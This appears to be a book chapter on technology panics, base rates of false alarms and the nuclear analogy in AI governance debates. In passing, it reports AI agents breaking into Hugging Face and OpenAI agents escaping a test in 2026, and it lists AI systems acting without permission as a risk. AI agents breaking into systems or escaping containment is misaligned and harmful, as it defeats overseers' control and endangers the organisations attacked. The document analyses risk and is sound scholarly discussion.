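The idea of a moral panic comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who in 1972 published a study of the mods and rockers, two British youth groups. They had fought in seaside towns in 1964, and newspapers had exaggerated the damage. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) quotes Cohen's account of how such a panic unfolds. People come to see some group or event as a threat to society's values, and the press describes it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and experts offer solutions. The panic then fades or leads to new laws. A moral panic can form around a real threat, as Cohen noted in a later edition of his book.

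*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) shows that people have regularly had the same worries about new media. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Many parents today would rather their children listened to radio plays than used their phones.

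Orben, a psychologist, named her cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll the same boulder uphill for ever. She describes four stages:

1. People become worried about a new technology, often because they connect it with a change in society that already troubles them.
2. Politicians win attention by taking up the worry, but leave scientists to find the answer.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that would let them apply what earlier researchers learned about older technologies.
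4. They work too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology arrives, and the cycle begins again.

In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring in laws restricting them. Teenage aggression continued, and people have since blamed it on video games, song lyrics and YouTube.

Orben's cycle is weaker support for dismissing AI risk than it may seem. She defines technology panics as times when the population is "gripped by intense worry and concern about a certain technology", and people can be intensely worried for good reason. Her main complaint is about wasted research. She also doubts that governments can wait for good evidence, because by the time a technology's harms are clear, society may depend on it too heavily to change course easily. Citing the communications scholar Cees Hamelink, she notes that the past is often too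 different from the future to predict what a new technology will do.

Thierer is more hostile to alarm. He was then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University. He used "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic response to the emergence or use of media or technologies, "especially by the young". He argued that such panics depend on threat inflation, in which influential people stir up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify.

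Thierer also offers a useful way to test an alarm. An argument from fear usually claims that a particular choice could lead to something terrible, so people should avoid it. Thierer asks whether there is good evidence that the choice causes the harm, whether something else could explain it, whether everyone would react in the same way, and whether a milder remedy than a ban would work. His example is the claim that violent games make children violent, which is hard to defend on any of these points.

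Thierer opposes regulating in advance and prefers to let people adapt to harms as they appear, with help from education. That may be sensible for most online harms, because people can learn from early mistakes, but it cannot work for a harm that leaves nobody alive to learn from it. People disagree about whether AI could cause that kind of harm.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, called 2023 and 2024 "banner years" for technopanics about AI. They quoted the 2013 definition but left out its last words, "especially by the young". Those words describe most of the cases that Thierer and Orben discuss, which concern radio, comics, television, games and social media. People usually feared addiction, aggression and moral decline, which are hard to measure and have many other causes. Thierer also discusses cybersecurity, including warnings of a "digital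 Pearl Harbor", but even an attack of that kind would fall far short of extinction. The record of media panics is therefore a better guide to claims that chatbots harm teenagers than to claims that AI could kill everyone.

### Andreessen's use of the charge

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) accuses AI's critics of moral panic. He claims that every new technology that matters has sparked one, and lists electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples. For evidence he points to the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old fears about technology. He accepts that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about, but he calls moral panics irrational "by [their] very nature" because they inflate a concern that may be legitimate into hysteria.

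Andreessen's definition makes his argument circular. He counts a worry as a panic only if it is exaggerated, so he must show that people exaggerate the danger from AI before he can call their worry a panic, and he cannot show that from the history of radio. Cohen and Orben use "panic" for a pattern of public reaction, which a historian can recognise without knowing how large the danger was.

He also argues that AI has no goals and will not try to kill anyone, because it is not alive. This is little comfort, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not alive. His better objection is to ask what would falsify the prediction that AI will kill everyone, and how people would know they were approaching the danger. Anyone who warns of extinction should be able to say what evidence would reassure them.

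In the margins of Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted that a technology would have bad results and, if so, where those people were in the Pessimists Archive. One such person was Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons at Harvard, who warned in 1925 that adding lead to petrol would endanger the public. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades, and drivers in Algeria, the last country to give it up for cars, could still buy it in 2021. Cars, which are on Andreessen's own list, now kill more than a million people a year. Most people still think cars are worth having, but anyone who feared a century ago that they would kill people was right.

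Fortune (2023) noted that AI is central to many of the start-ups Andreessen invests in. He, in turn, suggests that some executives want regulation to shut out competitors and that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". We can't judge from either side's income whether the danger is real. In a later interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he still argued that many common fears about technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity.

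### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

People often assert that most alarms about technology prove wrong, but they rarely count them. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on psychologists' fear of technology, claims that early concerns have historically turned out to be overinflated once a technology was in mass use. The best-known attempt at a count, from research on health and the environment, suggests that most alarms do not prove wrong.

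In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which governments had regulated a danger that did not exist. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 alleged examples, many of them from a few books by critics of regulation. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had published an earlier form of the analysis in 2007 as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

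Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases met both conditions. For evidence, Hansen and Tickner relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, and on individual studies only where there was no such review.

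| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Health effects of mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

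Of the four, the American response to swine flu in 1976 did the most harm. A new strain infected a dozen soldiers at an army base and one died, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because it seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

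In 1977 the US Congress required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats, though apparently not in people. The other two cases were American regulators' long reluctance to approve irradiated food and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a fungus destroyed much of the harvest. Swine flu and the fungus were natural threats, so only saccharin and irradiated food were false alarms about a product or technology.

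Critics had picked out all 88 cases as false warnings, so the finding that four were false shows how unreliable the critics' lists were. The count can't be used to estimate how often warnings in general come true, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 95% of them are right.

The rules also made it hard for a case to qualify. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and vaccination rates in Britain fell. Large studies later found no link, so most people would call this a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no government restricted the vaccine. Some of their other decisions are debatable, such as listing the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe.

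Hansen and Tickner openly favour precaution. They call the fear of false alarms "misplaced" and argue that regulators worry too little about dangers they have missed. They also concede that sorting the cases required judgement and that other researchers might count differently. Their work still seriously weakens the claim that past alarms were mostly empty, because nearly a third of the supposed false alarms turned out to be real risks.

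### Five warnings of large-scale harm

Few of those 88 cases threatened a whole society. Five warnings, one of them also on Hansen and Tickner's list, are closer in scale to the warnings about AI. For each, we need to know what people feared, who warned them, how people responded, what happened, and what would have happened if they had done nothing.

The last of these questions is the hardest and the most important. A false alarm is a warning about a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. An averted harm is one that people prevented by acting on the warning. In both cases people hear a frightening prediction and then see no disaster, so they can easily mistake one for the other.

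| What people feared | Who warned | What people did | What happened | Likely result without action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An atomic bomb ignites the atmosphere | Edward Teller, 1942 | Physicists calculated the risk, then tested the bomb | No ignition | The same | False alarm |
| Altered microbes spread disease | Molecular biologists, 1971–75 | A pause, then safety rules | No epidemic of the kind they feared | Unclear for the riskiest experiments | Undecided |
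| Industrial gases destroy the ozone layer | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, 1974 | Governments phased out the gases | Damage, then slow recovery | Severe loss of ozone worldwide | Averted harm |
| Computers fail in the year 2000 | Programmers and consultants | Large-scale repairs | Scattered faults | Many more faults, but probably no collapse | Averted harm, on a smaller scale than many feared |
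| Tiny machines copy themselves out of control | Eric Drexler, 1986 | Debate and voluntary guidelines | Nobody built such machines | Probably the same so far | Undecided |

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley to plan the atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked the group whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the fire would spread around the world. Hans Bethe calculated that this was almost impossible, because the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. The first test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere.

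The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was a false alarm in the strictest sense, since worrying about it could not change how nitrogen behaves. It did not become a panic. The public knew nothing of it, and the physicists went ahead after examining it and being reassured by their calculations. They were not completely certain, however. In 1946 Teller and two colleagues at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, wrote up the argument and recommended further work, because the reasoning was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. Bomb designers could make large mistakes. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to produce about 6 megatons, but it produced 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

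Biologists had no comparable calculation for the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, warned him that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers to delay certain recombinant DNA experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk, such as the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

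The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules in 1976 and began to relax the rules a few years later. By then its researchers had put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into gut bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The alarm therefore looks false for ordinary experiments. We cannot tell whether it was false for the riskiest ones, because the safeguards may have prevented accidents and biologists can use the same techniques to make a disease more dangerous.

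Molina and Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. They argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground, causing skin cancer and damaging crops.

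Manufacturers disputed the theory for years. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened it into a near-total ban. In a NASA simulation where CFC production kept growing, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The exact figure depends on the assumed growth, but scientists understand the chemistry well and had already measured the damage. This is the clearest averted harm of the five. Ozone depletion was on Hansen and Tickner's list of alleged false alarms only because a 1994 book had dismissed it.

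The year 2000 problem is harder to judge. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. Warnings ranged from wrong bills and pension payments to failing power grids and a collapse of the banks. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people decided that the problem had been a hoax.

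The best evidence that the Year 2000 computer repairs were largely unnecessary is that countries such as Italy, which started late and spent much less, also had few problems. But some of these countries relied less on old computers, and all of them could use software that manufacturers had already corrected. Faults that programmers missed did cause harm. In January 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 women received wrong estimates of the risk that their baby had Down's syndrome. The repairs must have prevented many similar errors, although they probably did not prevent a collapse of society, and some of the money was surely wasted.

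Drexler's machines were the most speculative of these dangers. In his book *Engines of Creation*, he imagined molecule-sized devices that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If some escaped and could feed on plants, they might multiply until they consumed the living world, an outcome known as "grey goo". Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine in 2000 and proposed giving up some lines of research. The chemist Richard Smalley replied that such machines were impossible.

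In 2004 Drexler himself and Chris Phoenix argued that factories working at the molecular scale would not need machines that could survive and multiply on their own, so an accident was unlikely. They still thought someone might build such machines deliberately. Nobody has, and not because of any law. The grey goo warning was a false alarm for the two or three decades that followed it. Nobody knows yet how dangerous the machines would be, because there are none to test. AI was in a similar position when Drexler first gave the warning, but researchers can now run experiments on capable systems.

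### How the choice of cases changes the answer

To make a prediction from a history like this, we need a base rate, the share of past warnings that proved false. The base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases we compare the new one with. Even for the five cases above, the rate is uncertain because two are undecided. One of the five was a false alarm, which makes the share 20%, but it would rise to 60% if both undecided cases also turned out to be false alarms. The cases are also not a random sample, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for warnings in general.

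The same happens with Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases. Under their rules, just under 5% were genuine false alarms. If we keep only the real risks and the genuine false alarms, the share rises to 12.5%, or 4 in 32. Also counting the 11 alarms that led to no regulation as false gives 17% of the full list, and adding the 32 uncertain cases gives 53%. That last figure is certainly too high, because one of the 11 was the alarm about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Still, a critic and a supporter of precaution could reach very different base rates from the same list.

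It is even less clear which list AI belongs on. A chatbot that keeps teenagers awake resembles television. A model that helps someone design a disease is closer to recombinant DNA, and an automated weapon is closer to other weapons. There may be no good precedent for a system that escapes control, apart from imaginary ones such as grey goo. AI is a general-purpose technology used across most of the economy, so a single base rate for "AI" would combine all of these different risks. A narrower reference class is usually more relevant, but it soon contains too few cases to estimate a rate.

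Selective memory also distorts lists of past alarms. The Pessimists Archive collects fears that look foolish now. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) has the opposite bias, because its case studies all describe early warnings that people ignored. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. A reader who knew only one of these collections would be too calm or too worried about new technology.

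People also tend to remember a correct warning as part of the story of a disaster, not as an alarm about technology. They associate leaded petrol with the history of public health, and few would put it on a list of panics. Warnings that helped avert harm are even easier to misclassify. Successful repairs to computer systems in 1999 made the warnings about the Y2K bug look more like hysteria in 2000.

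Unlike other alarms, warnings of human extinction have a survivorship problem, because a correct one would have left nobody to record it. Even philosophers who count survival as evidence of low risk should not treat a long list of failed doomsday predictions as strong evidence about AI, because most of those predictions came from religious prophecy or guesswork and had nothing to do with computers.

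### From a starting estimate to a judgement

A base rate can still serve as a starting estimate. Suppose someone estimates that one in ten alarming predictions about new technologies comes true, so she puts the odds that the latest prediction is true at 1 to 9. She then finds evidence about the technology that is five times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. The odds become 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. If she had started at 50%, the same evidence would have raised her estimate to about 83%.

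The choice of reference class therefore matters most when there is little direct evidence, as with Drexler's machines in 1986. As evidence accumulates, the estimates of people who started from different base rates should converge. A critic who still cites the fear of comic books after AI systems have begun to break into companies is failing to adjust the starting estimate for that evidence.

The history of panics also helps us spot common mistakes. People have often blamed a technology for a trend that began before it, or assumed that it would affect everyone in the same way. They have treated frightening stories as measurements, and called for bans without considering milder options. All of these mistakes appear in arguments about AI, and it is reasonable to want stronger evidence before accepting a warning that contains them.

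A warning can sound hysterical and still be correct. In 1924 newspapers ran lurid stories about "loony gas" after workers making the lead additive for petrol became delirious and died. The additive went on to poison people for most of a century. A calm tone doesn't make a claim correct either, since manufacturers were calm about lead for decades.

A low base rate doesn't always justify doing nothing, either. If only one warning in twenty is right, ignoring all of them makes sense when the harm is small and repairable, but not when it is enormous and permanent. Precautions can also hurt people, as the swine flu vaccinations did. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless doubt that the decision to vaccinate was an overreaction given what scientists knew in 1976, when experts feared a return of the influenza that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919.

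Bethe addressed the fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere by calculating how quickly hot air loses energy. He could not have learned how nitrogen behaves by counting earlier doomsday predictions. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, because no theory reliably predicts how a much more capable system will behave. Researchers have to rely on tests of existing systems, incidents such as the break-ins of 2026, and arguments about what future systems could do.

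## How the nuclear analogy is used in AI debates, and how to test it

Many arguments about what future AI systems could do rest on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Sometimes people make the comparison only to convey that the matter is serious. More often they use it to argue for a conclusion, such as that the world needs inspectors for AI because it has them for nuclear plants. Philosophers and historians have long studied arguments from analogy, and their work offers some good ways to test them.

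### Shared features and causal links

An argument from analogy uses a source case, which people know fairly well, to draw a conclusion about a target case, which they know less well. Here the source is nuclear weapons and the target is AI. Someone making the argument points out features that the two share, names another feature of nuclear weapons, and concludes that AI probably has it too.

However many features two things share, an analogy between them is only useful if those features bear on the conclusion. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that the other planets had living creatures, because they go round the Sun and get their light from it, as the Earth does, and some of them spin on an axis or have moons. His astronomy was sound, but these similarities do not show that a planet is fit to live on. He needed to compare air, water and temperature,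 and he knew almost nothing about those.

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse separated two sorts of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are the likenesses between source and target, such as the Earth and Jupiter both having moons. Vertical relations hold within each case, between the shared features and the feature at issue, and they should be causal if the argument makes a prediction. Reid's argument, like others of its kind, has many horizontal relations but no vertical one.

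Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), sets two requirements for an analogy. The person making it must explain how the shared features lead to the conclusion in the source case. There must also be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, and no known difference that would break it. A difference that plays no part in the connection does not weaken the analogy, however striking it is.

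One argument is that governments could control AI because they have, for the most part, controlled the bomb. Roughly, they could do so because bomb fuel comes from large, expensive plants that spies and inspectors can find. The objection that people can copy a computer program in minutes matters because it bears on whether governments could find AI in the same way, whereas the fact that a program does not explode is a real difference but has no bearing on this.

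### What leaders do with history

Officials rarely examine analogies with such care. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history at Harvard, recommended a simple routine. Before drawing any lesson, an official should write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present case, then list how it resembles and differs from each past case that comes to mind. One of their examples is the swine flu programme of 1976, when officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. A list of differences would have included antibiotics, which by 1976 could treat the pneumonia that had killed many people in 1918.

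In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong examined a more damaging case, the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Many of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers thought of Korea, where American troops had turned back an invasion in 1950. George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Korea had had a stable government and United Nations backing, while South Vietnam had neither. He thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but his colleagues dismissed this. Khong concluded that leaders do think with analogies, and don't just use them to justify decisions they have already made, but that they tend to do it badly. They pick a past case because of superficial similarities, then keep relying on it despite contrary evidence.

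That is a reason to be suspicious of the nuclear analogy, but it doesn't prove the analogy is bad. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, mention that researchers at Cambridge have suggested 55 analogies for AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear one has become dominant. That may be because it is the most accurate, or because a nuclear explosion is easy to picture.

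### Danger, race and remedy

Speakers use the comparison to make claims about the size of the danger, about a race between countries, and about the remedy.

The 2023 statement that Horvitz signed is about the size of the danger and ranks extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Klyman and Piliero report that Elon Musk has gone further, calling AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons.

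American officials often use the nuclear analogy to describe a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the current AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used the nuclear comparison to suggest AI versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, and of the US commission that regulates nuclear power. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also cited the IAEA as an example when an interviewer asked whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz recount this in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

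Anthropic's Dario Amodei is harder to classify. He recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees, according to a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* (given in Russian in Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs* and summarised in Romanian in Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*). He has compared himself with Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the bomb, and has described the most powerful models as nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. The comparison with nuclear material conveys danger but also suggests a remedy, since governments guard such material.

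A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons but need quite different rules, and two countries might race to develop a technology that could never kill anybody.

The claim about size is really a comparison of two quantities rather than an argument from analogy, so it needs an estimate of both. Knowing how a bomb destroys a city doesn't show how AI might kill anyone. The nuclear comparison in the 2023 statement probably served to show readers how seriously the signatories took the matter, and their evidence had to come from elsewhere.

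### The Manhattan Project as a model

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. One government chose a single device, put the army in charge and paid for everything, and the physicists would know at once whether the device worked. AI development has almost none of these features. According to a count cited by Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. There is also no agreed test for whether a government has succeeded. An official who asks for a new Manhattan Project may therefore be asking for little more than urgency and a lot of money.

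The Manhattan Project is evidence that a country can keep racing against an opponent who has largely dropped out, a lesson the project's modern admirers seldom mention. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and that Germany could be building them. Gibbons recalls that Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. The fear was reasonable in 1939. But the German Army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany never got a reactor to work. American investigators learned in late 1944 how far behind the Germans were, and the project continued.

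Other writers compare AI with the early Cold War rather than with the bomb programme. An OpenAI paper on AI and international security suggests that the first years of the Cold War may be the closest precedent, because several powerful technologies arrived together and changed how governments thought about security. This claim is weaker than the comparison with the bomb and easier to defend, since it doesn't require AI to resemble any particular weapon.

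In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilising, because the only time anyone dropped atomic bombs was when the United States had a monopoly. The reason would be that a country with a monopoly need not fear retaliation. The nuclear history supports this less well than it seems to. The United States dropped both bombs within three days, at the end of a world war. It dropped no more before its monopoly ended in 1949, even during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. It is also unclear what retaliation with an AI system would involve.

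### Likenesses and differences

Klyman and Piliero use a method similar to Neustadt and May's, listing ten similarities and ten differences between the two technologies. The table below includes several of these and some from Kahn and Horowitz. The last column shows which claim each feature affects, because a difference that makes a proposed remedy unworkable may not affect the danger.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Claim it affects |
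|---|---|---|---|
| **Likenesses** | | | |
| Possible global catastrophe | Blast, fallout, perhaps famine | Misuse or loss of control, by disputed routes | Danger |
| Rival great powers | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China | Race |
| Room for miscalculation | False warnings, misread exercises | Misread progress, systems that act without permission | Danger, race |
| Peaceful and harmful uses | Reactors and bombs | New medicines and new poisons | Remedy |
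| Need for special hardware | Plants that make bomb fuel | Advanced chips | Remedy |
| **Differences** | | | |
| Harm so far | Two cities destroyed in 1945 | No mass deaths | Danger, remedy |
| Range of uses | Weapons and some electricity | Most of the economy | Race, remedy |
| Strategic value | Enormous from the first bomb | Grows with performance | Race |
| Main developers | States | Companies | Race, remedy |
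| Ease of copying | Low: fuel and warheads are bulky and guarded | High: anyone can copy a published model | Remedy |
| Line between civil and military work | Fairly clear: reactors can run without bomb-grade fuel | None | Remedy |

Most of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons count against a nuclear-style remedy. Only one, the absence of mass deaths from AI, bears on the size of the danger, and it shows that the evidence is thinner, not that the danger is smaller. Some of the differences would make a dangerous AI system worse than a bomb, since a system, unlike a warhead, can be copied and posted on the internet.

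### Forty-three works on nuclear lessons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history, strategy or institutions. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their reference lists. She included works that explicitly drew on the nuclear domain and whose main aim was to understand AI's risks or governance. She excluded those that made no recommendations or that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory.

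Her first group of works covers the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody knew how to control one. These works differ on secrecy. Katja Grace found that Szilard's attempts to persuade fellow physicists to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. He concludes that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe think secrecy is itself harmful because it prevents proper deliberation and destroys the trust that cooperation needs.

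A second group concerns international security. Hatz found that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, though many see a risk of such a race in military AI. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues built a mathematical model that combines an arms race with a race for patents, in which the first to succeed gains most. In their model, the risk is especially high when competitors are closely matched, and spending on safety can increase it by encouraging a competitor to deploy a less mature system sooner.

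The remaining works cover international institutions, for which the IAEA is a popular model, and domestic safety rules. Those on domestic rules mostly borrow from nuclear power, not weapons. One proposal would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below a preset limit, as nuclear operators must. Hatz finds the writers who compare AI to nuclear power fairly optimistic, and their comparison is more modest than the one with the bomb.

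Hatz concludes that the analogy has three uses even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely alike. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a contest with very high stakes, and warnings about what has failed. It also widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, because governments in the 1940s seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

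Her selection rules would have excluded an article that argued only that the analogy fails and recommended nothing, so she mostly read scholars who already saw some use for nuclear history. The review is therefore better evidence of how scholars use the analogy than of how often it leads them to the right answer.

### What the critics object to

Kahn and Horowitz think the analogy is fundamentally wrong. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. A country also gets most of the political value of nuclear weapons from its first one, whereas the value of AI grows gradually. Their most important objection is about what they call excludability, or how far someone can keep others from getting a resource. A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and they argue that AI has nothing equivalent.

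The nearest candidate is the advanced chip. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines from one company in the Netherlands, ASML. Kahn and Horowitz answer that smugglers have taken many restricted chips to China, that Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms can do more with less hardware. Klyman and Piliero also criticize the analogy, but they count chips in its favor and call the need for physical inputs a "fortunate similarity". The two pairs don't really disagree about the facts. The important questions are how long a few countries can keep control of the best chips and how much a rival could do with slightly worse ones.

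Kahn and Horowitz also overstate the contrast. They describe bomb fuel as a scarce mineral, but uranium ore is fairly common and plutonium comes from reactors. The difficult part is the industrial process that turns ordinary uranium into bomb fuel, and making chips is a difficult industrial process too. Their objection is stronger when it turns to what happens after the bomb or model is built. A country that finishes a bomb has one bomb, whereas a company that finishes a model can copy it at almost no cost and usually has a commercial reason to let millions of people use it. The *Foreign Affairs* essay makes the same point in a sentence that Gibbons quotes, saying that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

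The essay also challenges the claim that nuclear governance worked, which people who want to copy it usually assume. According to Minval Politika, it argues that cost, changes of government and superpower pressure often did more than international institutions to keep countries from building the bomb. Four determined countries built it anyway. The essay also attributes part of the long nuclear peace to luck. Neustadt and May wanted officials to make this sort of check, because copying a system can't reproduce a success it never had. Eighty years of survival are also hard to learn from. If nobody can tell how much the treaties and hotlines reduced the chance of war, there is no guarantee that similar arrangements would reduce the risks of AI.

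Several critics add that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, and they doubt that governments will accept strict rules without one. But Hiroshima did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept the first American plan for international control, which failed within a few years. And governments agreed to phase out CFCs after scientists measured ozone loss, without waiting for mass deaths. A demonstration that people can see and trust seems to help, but it need not be a catastrophe.

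Gibbons, in an essay for the national security magazine War on the Rocks, finds the analogy useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while company heads answer to investors.

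Gibbons makes a similar comparison with what the Pentagon calls "surety", the effort to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. States guard their warheads with soldiers and fit them with devices to prevent unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their products widely. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to keep its own agents inside a test. Gibbons concludes that surety will be much harder for AI, and that companies may have to delay their most capable models. She objects to the analogy because it makes AI sound easier to control than it is.

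Some critics would still use the nuclear comparison but change which part of it they apply to AI. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, argues that nuclear winter is a better comparison than nuclear attack. It warns that treating AI as a sudden, overwhelming blow may bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Nuclear winter is a good match in at least one way, because scientists still disagree about how severe it would be. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast by two specialists in nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. They say the same is true of nuclear weapons, so their warning about the analogy also relies on it a little.

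### How far Hatz answers them

Hatz thinks that critics who list differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook most of the analogy's purpose. Many of the scholars she reviewed agree that nobody should copy a nuclear institution for AI. If a nuclear policy worked for a reason that does not hold for AI, learning about that difference is useful.

Hatz is right that a comparison can teach something even where it fails. But warnings from history still have to pass Bartha's tests. Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project is a warning for AI companies only because rivals might spy on them too. Hatz allows for this when she writes that the three uses benefit from "some minimal commonality". A critic could reply that nobody can tell whether there is enough commonality without going through the differences, which is what Kahn and Horowitz were doing.

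Her third use is the most open to abuse, because a respectable precedent can get a proposal a hearing whether or not the proposal is any good. Khong's advisers had such a precedent too. In AI debates, people can cite the plans of 1946 to support international control, or the Manhattan Project to support a crash programme to beat China.

Kahn and Horowitz argue that working on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical solutions, such as technical standards and the regulators that already exist for medicines and aircraft. People make a similar claim about fear of extinction, that it displaces other concerns. Kahn and Horowitz offer no evidence that anyone has neglected standards because of the analogy. Their claim might be true of a small ministry with three people working on AI, but larger governments can pursue both an international agency and these other solutions.

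### Scorpions, chicken and stags

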